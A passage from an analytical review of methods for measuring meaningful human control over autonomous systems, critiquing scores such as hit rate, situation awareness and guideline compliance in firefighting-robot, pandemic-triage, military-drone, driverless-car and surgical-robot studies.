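For the firefighting robot, the scenario could be that it leaves a victim in a smoke-filled room. The statement about sufficient control would only need "automated vehicle" changed to "robot". Steering torque and every prediction based on it would be useless. Researchers could instead measure how long the operator takes to reclaim the decision and how much time then remains before the smoke reaches the victim. That remaining time would be the counterpart of time to collision. They might also need to restore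 the property that the driving study left out, because two versions of the robot could differ in which decisions they leave to the operator.

The procedure therefore generalizes mainly in the order of its steps. Most of the effort goes into the fourth step, where almost nothing carries over to a new context.

George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use such experiments as evidence when seeking approval for a car, and that licensing bodies could use them to test drivers and remote operators. They sensibly warn that if the automation in a licensing test is badly designed, examiners will measure how well people cope with a bad design rather than how competent they are.

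Both uses would require a standard for what counts as good enough, which the procedure does not provide. It also gives no guidance on what to conclude when feelings and behaviour disagree. Researchers choose the objective measures because they expect them to match people's perceptions, so they might take a mismatch as a reason to replace the measure. Replacing reaction time for that reason would be a mistake, because a driver who steers away late leaves the motorcyclist less room even if she feels in control.

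## What happens to the measures as autonomy rises

Most of the measures so far assess how well people use their power to step in. As a system does more without approval, people have less to do. A measure can then stop producing a number, or it can keep producing one that has little to do with control, which is harder to notice. Two experiments published in 2025 varied autonomy within a single task, which makes the effect on the measures fairly easy to see.

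### One task, two firefighting robots

In the firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, each of the 72 participants supervised two robots. The cautious robot handed about 71% of decisions to the participant, and the more autonomous one about 19%. All participants saw the situation, the options and the predicted moral sensitivity. One group also saw how much each feature, such as the number of victims, had contributed to the prediction. Another group also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

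To score control, the researchers used the cascade from their 2024 method but replaced much of the evidence behind it.

| Aspect | Evidence in the 2024 method | Evidence in the 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Planned division of tasks and the operator's own report | Seven statements about experienced control |
| Involvement | Planned role and SAGAT questions about the surroundings | SAGAT questions about the surroundings |
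| Understanding | SAGAT questions about the robot | SAGAT questions about the robot |
| Ability to interact | Hit rate and true discovery rate | Share of correct responses |
| Moral responsibility | Interview and compliance with guidelines | Two ratings of responsibility |

They rescaled all five results from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the control score. This gives the cascade the common scale it had lacked, but they simply assumed that three quarters of the way up a rating scale is equivalent to answering 75% of the questions correctly. They also dropped the first step of the cascade, which took the higher of human and robot control, and ran one mission per robot instead of several. They interviewed 22 participants about their reasons but did not use the answers in the score. They mainly kept the minimum rule and the awareness questions from 2024.

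Control averaged 50.6% over the cautious robot and 46.9% over the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). In each mission, participants answered eight questions about the surroundings and eight about the robot, so each answer counted for 12.5 percentage points, more than three times the difference. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on the score.

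Verhagen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement leads to more meaningful human control. This may well be true, but some of the difference they found could come from how they scored interaction. Participants could miss a necessary intervention only with the more autonomous robot, and with that robot interaction was the lowest of the five results for about 14 of them. If each of those 14 would otherwise have scored 19 points higher, the overall difference would disappear. An increase that large seems unlikely for all of them, so the scoring rule probably explains only part of the difference. The rule is also defensible, because a robot that keeps decisions it should hand over leaves more for its operator to catch.

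The measure of operational control has a more serious problem. Four of its seven statements are about the strain of making decisions: time pressure, unclear guidelines, discomfort, and decisions the participant would not want to make in real life. An operator who makes hardly any decisions feels little of this strain, so she will probably score well. Operational control was the lowest result in 26% of cases with the cautious robot but in only 12% with the more autonomous one. If a robot decided everything, its operator could get a high score for control because she had no decisions to make.

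The responsibility ratings may also hide an effect of autonomy. Participants rated their own responsibility for bad outcomes and the robot's, each from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the two ratings, and the paper does not mention reversing the robot's rating first. Without a reversal, a participant who took all the responsibility (7 and 1) would get the same score as one who blamed only the robot (1 and 7). Evaluators would then miss a shift of blame from people to machines, which is one of the main things they should look for as autonomy rises.

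Using the lowest result as the control score can also hide improvements. Participants who saw possible consequences took back more decisions, and interaction was the lowest result in only 4% of their cases, compared with 10% and 16% in the other two groups. Their control score still did not rise detectably, because another result was then the lowest. Across all groups, the lowest result was most often understanding of the robot (39% of cases). Several questions about the robot tested memory of details that have little to do with control, such as which victim it had found in a particular office.

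Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots. Of these, 22 preferred the cautious one, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. The researchers take this as evidence that people want to be more involved, but the 22 are less than a third of all participants. Because the other 34 participants noticed no difference, evaluators also can't rely on operators to tell them how autonomous a robot is.

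### Pandemic triage with three kinds of agent

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) reused the simulated pandemic from the 2021 triage study, this time with 21 participants from outside medicine. As in the earlier study, participants worked first alone and then with three agents, but the order of the agents was now random. One agent advised them, one took the patients they assigned to it, and one handled every patient according to instructions they had given beforehand. The researchers divided meaningful human control into three components and measured each.

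| Component | What it is meant to capture | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Whether the person feels in control | Ratings of experienced control, and of contentment with four decisions shown again afterwards |
| Normative control | Whether the team follows rules set by an outside authority | Share of decisions that complied with triage guidelines, according to a medical expert |
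| Moral control | Whether the team acts on the person's own values | Match between each decision and the person's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession |

Neither measure of subjective control differed significantly between the four ways of working. The researchers nevertheless conclude, based on other ratings, that their subjective measures were sensitive enough to detect differences. With the autonomous agent, participants liked the task less, found it less believable and reported a lower "moral load", meaning they put less effort into weighing moral principles. None of these ratings measures control, and a low moral load could just mean that someone has stopped thinking about decisions they are responsible for.

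In 2021, by contrast, health professionals said they felt no control over the autonomous agent. Professionals may notice the loss of control more than other people do. The order of the agents may also have mattered, since the autonomous one always came last in 2021.

Compliance with guidelines did vary. Overall, 54% of decisions complied. The share was highest when participants split the patients with the agent and lowest when they worked alone. The autonomous agent did not differ significantly in compliance from participants working alone.

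Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a team can follow the rules by coincidence, without anyone controlling it, but they consider regular compliance over many decisions better evidence. Their results suggest a stronger objection, because participants complied least when they made every decision themselves and so had the most control. Lack of practice may partly explain this, as they always worked alone first. With the autonomous agent, compliance mostly reflected how the researchers had programmed the agent.

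The guidelines also did not always give one right answer. The expert, who had worked as an ambulance nurse for more than 20 years, judged patients one at a time without knowing how many beds were free. Some participants apparently sent a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone sicker. This broke the guideline for that patient but may have served the guideline's purpose of doing good for as many people as possible. Someone who controls the team thoughtfully can therefore comply with the guidelines less than someone who applies them mechanically.

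The measure of moral control failed. If a participant wanted to give married people priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The averages were close to zero for all four ways of working. The researchers suspect that direct questions did not make participants think deeply enough about their values. This can't be the whole explanation, because the autonomous agent was programmed with each participant's stated values. Its decisions should have matched those values at least slightly, yet its average was −0.14. The scoring probably contributed, because, as the paper describes it, the score ignores symptoms. Correctly sending home a married patient who is barely ill therefore counts as going against the participant's values.

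### When the robot takes over only the driving

In both experiments, the more autonomous agent took over moral decisions. Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), which also contains the 2024 method and the 2025 experiment, describes a robot that took over only the driving. Four people used the robot to search a small model building for victims, viewing a camera image blurred to imitate smoke. With one system, they steered the robot by joystick. With the other, they marked doors, victims and obstacles on a map, and the robot suggested three destinations and drove itself to the one they chose.

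All four participants said they had more control, and found control easier, when the robot drove itself. It also crashed less, with a median of 0.5 crashes compared with 3 by joystick. However, two participants felt restricted by having only three destinations to choose from. Participants also explored fewer rooms in the time available when the robot drove itself (a median of 37.5% compared with 87.5% by joystick) and found fewer victims (33% compared with 75%).

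Four people are too few to establish much, but their answers suggest that more autonomy does not always mean less human control. The effect depends on which decisions the robot takes over. A robot that avoids obstacles by itself can leave its operator more attention for deciding where to search, while one that chooses between victims takes away a decision the operator should be responsible for. The share of decisions a robot makes is therefore a poor measure of how much control the operator keeps.

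Another 26 people only watched videos of the two systems, and their ratings showed the opposite pattern. They thought that steering by joystick would involve less work and give the operator better awareness, and most preferred it. Verhagen concludes that such videos are a poor substitute for using the robot. Evaluators should also be careful with ratings from anyone else who has never operated the system they are judging.

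When Verhagen moved from a computer game to this physical robot, he relied on people's ratings, interviews and counts of crashes, rooms and victims. He did not use the traceability score or SAGAT. So only part of the firefighting method carried over to the next firefighting robot, even though he had helped develop the method. A later chapter of the dissertation argues that the field has many methods but no central documentation of them, and recommends shared study templates and modular simulations so that researchers can reuse and compare methods.

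### Measures in, on and off the loop

When a human operator approves every action, evaluators can plant bad proposals and measure the hit rate, which is the share she rejects. If she steers the robot entirely by remote control, there are no proposals to reject, so the hit rate is undefined. Evaluators can ask her questions about the situation in both cases, because she needs to know what is happening to decide what to do.

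On the loop, all the measures can be calculated. This is the role for which Verhagen and colleagues designed the firefighting method.

When humans are off the loop, nobody can correct the robot's errors, so every error counts as a miss. The hit rate is then 0% for every design and can't distinguish a carefully prepared robot from a reckless one. The true discovery rate is undefined because there are no interventions. Someone watching the robot might still answer every SAGAT question correctly, but this would only show that she knows about events she cannot change.

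The firefighting version of the traceability score has a similar problem. An operator who cannot intervene gets 0 for her ability to interact, so her final score is also 0. That score is correct for her, but the robot's behaviour may still trace back to a designer or commander, and only the version for cars can include them.

The time an operator has to intervene matters more than her formal role. Suppose she needs eight seconds to notice an error, decide what to do and press the button. She is on the loop if the robot waits 30 seconds before acting on a decision, but in practice she is off the loop if it waits only three, even though she has the same screen and button.

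Evaluators should therefore separate errors that someone could have corrected in time from those that nobody could. If a robot makes ten of each and the operator catches eight of the correctable ones, her overall hit rate is 40%. Reporting 80% for the correctable errors and 0% for the others is more useful, because it shows that more training would do little about half of the errors. For those, the designers would have to slow the robot down, or someone would have to make the decisions in advance.

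### Control exercised in advance

People may be unable to intervene while a system is running because the connection fails, the mission requires radio silence, events move too fast, or there are too many machines to supervise (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025). Their paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, presents five team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide a task, and links each pattern to what people need to keep control.

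| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One person directs or corrects the system while it runs | Situation awareness |
| Distributed real-time control | Several people share this job, like the crew of a Reaper drone | Situation awareness across the team |
| Prior control | Someone gives precise instructions hours or days before | Anticipatory awareness |
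| Goal-based control | Someone sets a goal in advance and the system chooses how to reach it | Anticipatory awareness and an understanding of the system |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to and otherwise work separately | Justified trust |

Anticipatory awareness is the ability to imagine the morally relevant situations that may arise, including what the system would do in them. It goes beyond projection, which starts from what is happening now. Someone who instructs a firefighting robot the day before a fire cannot project from where the smoke is, as an operator during the fire can.

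In one example, a person sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude and plans a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the village is as she expected, she has control over the drone even though she cannot contact it. If the drone meets a funeral procession she had not anticipated, van Diggelen and colleagues would say she may have lost control. The drone would still have followed her instructions exactly, so obedience is not enough to establish control.

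A system's design can make its behavior easier to anticipate. The Harpy, a munition that attacks radar installations, searches for its target for at most two hours, so its operator only has to foresee what could happen in that time. It also looks for a specific radar signature. A drone that hunts a person from a picture of their face, as in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, has a much less specific goal. Its operator would need to know whether it attacks when bystanders surround the target, how it treats people who look alike and what it does when a face is partly hidden. According to the paper, probably no operator could know all this.

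In their earlier chapter on military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish three ways to control a machine in advance. One person can make the moral decision during preparation and leave the rest to the machine, for example by forbidding a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians. Several people can share the preparation. Or a human can prepare the mission and also make a final decision just before the machine acts.

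When a person makes the final decision, evaluators can still stage errors and calculate a hit rate for that step. But when several people share the preparation, evaluators have to check that at least one of those people understands both the system and their own responsibility. Otherwise, the evaluators may miss a responsibility gap.

Users may also want more control in advance. van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers carry out a virtual-reality mission with dog-shaped robots. Some soldiers considered meaningful human control important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions, because this would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when they could not see what a robot was doing. The researchers suggested more control in advance as one way to reduce communication, though the soldiers would still not know what an unseen robot was doing.

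### Testing foresight

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose assessing the "moral ability" of people who give instructions in advance, including whether these people can predict the moral context accurately enough, but do not say how to test this. According to the paper on the five patterns, researchers know far less about anticipatory awareness than about situation awareness.

Evaluators could adapt the existing measures in three steps:

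1. A planner writes the instructions, lists the morally sensitive situations she expects and predicts what the system will do in each.
2. Evaluators run many simulated missions with her instructions.
3. They count how many of the sensitive situations she had foreseen, and in how many of these the system behaved as she predicted.

Suppose 40 sensitive situations arise. If she had foreseen 34 of them, she scores 85% for anticipation. If the system behaved as she predicted in 30 of those 34, she scores 88% for understanding the system. Like the hit rate, both scores are the share of cases a person got right, but they measure what she knew beforehand.

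Someone other than the planner and the system's designers should write the simulated situations. If the planner and designers forgot about funeral processions when preparing the drone, they will probably forget them when preparing the test. Even if no unforeseen situation arises in 100 independent missions, the true rate could be as high as about 3% per mission (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

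Evaluators would also have to test designers, for example by asking them to predict the system's errors before a trial and comparing the predictions with what happens. They could ask managers how much time they think operators have, then compare the answers with measured reaction times.

But testing designers is not enough. For the drones in the film, van Diggelen and colleagues reject the argument that an operator who cannot predict a weapon could trust its manufacturer and certifying agency instead. They argue that those organisations are far from the attack and do not know the circumstances. This is stricter than the tracing condition, which a designer can satisfy. The two views may be close in practice, though, because a designer who does not know where people will use a weapon can hardly understand its likely effects.

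People can also exercise control by limiting where a system may operate. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles on its own, does so only in open waters, where targets can be clearly identified and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that for some very harmful and unpredictable systems there may be no acceptable context, which amounts to a ban.

Compliance is a better measure for such limits than it was for triage guidelines. If a commander may use the gun's autonomous mode only in open waters, evaluators can try to activate it near a port and count how often the software or the crew stops them. This tests the safeguard directly, so they don't have to infer control from a good outcome. They would still need to judge whether the limit itself is appropriate, because a crew can perfectly enforce one that allows too much.

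### Driverless cars, surgical robots and swarms

Outside the military, the same person can be on the loop for some decisions and off it for others. If a fallen tree blocks a driverless car's path, the car can stop and wait while its remote supervisor finds a way round. If a motorcyclist pulls out one second ahead, she can do nothing. Her hit rate is therefore meaningful only for events that leave her time to act. For the rest, evaluators have to examine the car's design and the company's limits on where it may drive.

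A passenger in a driverless car has a kind of goal-based control, which van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate with an ordinary navigation system. The user sets the destination, knows that roads lead there and expects the system to obey traffic rules, so she doesn't need to know how it plans a route. This may be enough to make her responsible for where she goes, but it does not make her responsible for how a driverless car responds to a motorcyclist on the way.

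If each supervisor watches several cars, a manager's staffing decision limits the hit rate. Suppose one person supervises n cars, each car makes r errors per hour at random times, and each error takes t hours to deal with. If errors cannot wait and she can only handle one at a time, the highest hit rate she can reach is roughly:

Maximum hit rate = 1 / (1 + n × r × t)

With ten cars, one error per car per hour and two minutes per error, this is 1 / (1 + 10/30), or 75%. With 30 cars it is 50%, even if she never loses concentration. An evaluator who tested her with a single car would not see this drop.

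Surgical robots have their own scale of autonomy. A common version runs from Level 0, where the surgeon does everything, to Level 5, where the robot needs no human. In between, a robot may carry out a task the surgeon gives it, such as a row of stitches, or propose plans for her to choose from. Evaluators could stage a badly placed stitch to see whether she stops the robot, or include a flawed plan to see whether she rejects it.

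These two hit rates would measure different abilities, because the surgeon may have several minutes to study a plan but less than a second to react before a needle goes into the wrong place. Stopping the robot may not be enough, because the patient still needs the operation. If surgeons get less practice as robots do more, a surgeon could catch every error and still be unable to finish safely by hand. Evaluators would need to test both whether surgeons catch errors and whether they can finish the operation themselves. An operator who takes back a decision from the firefighting robot, by contrast, usually only has to choose an option.

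For swarms, the result depends on whether the system is taken to be the whole swarm or each robot. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider real-time control of a swarm possible if people can think of it as a single system. In the swarm study discussed earlier, participants guided 20 robots as a group, so it made sense to ask about their awareness of the group. But if 200 robots each make five decisions an hour, there is a decision every 3.6 seconds, too many for one person to check. That person may be on the loop for the swarm's direction but off it for what each robot does when it finds a victim. If individual robots can face morally sensitive situations, people have to decide in advance how the robots should handle them, or the robots have to stop and ask.

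The table applies to a single type of decision at a time, because a person's role can differ from one decision to the next.

| Measure | In the loop | On the loop | Off the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability score | Can be calculated for the operator | Can be calculated for the operator | 0 for the operator, so evaluators have to score planners and designers |
| Situation awareness | Relevant to each approval | Relevant if there is time to act | Little use during operation, so evaluators should test foresight beforehand |
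| Hit rate | Share of bad proposals rejected | Share of errors corrected | 0% for every design |
| True discovery rate | Share of rejections that were needed | Share of interventions that were needed | Undefined |
| Felt control | May be low because of workload | May rise because there is less to do | Poor evidence of actual control |
| Interviews | Mainly with the operator | With the operator, designers and managers | Mainly with planners, designers and managers |
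| Compliance with guidelines | Weak evidence about the operator | Weak evidence about the operator and the system together | Mostly evidence about design and instructions |
| Compliance with limits on use | Useful as an additional check | Important where the operator may be too slow | Essential, together with a check that the limits are right |
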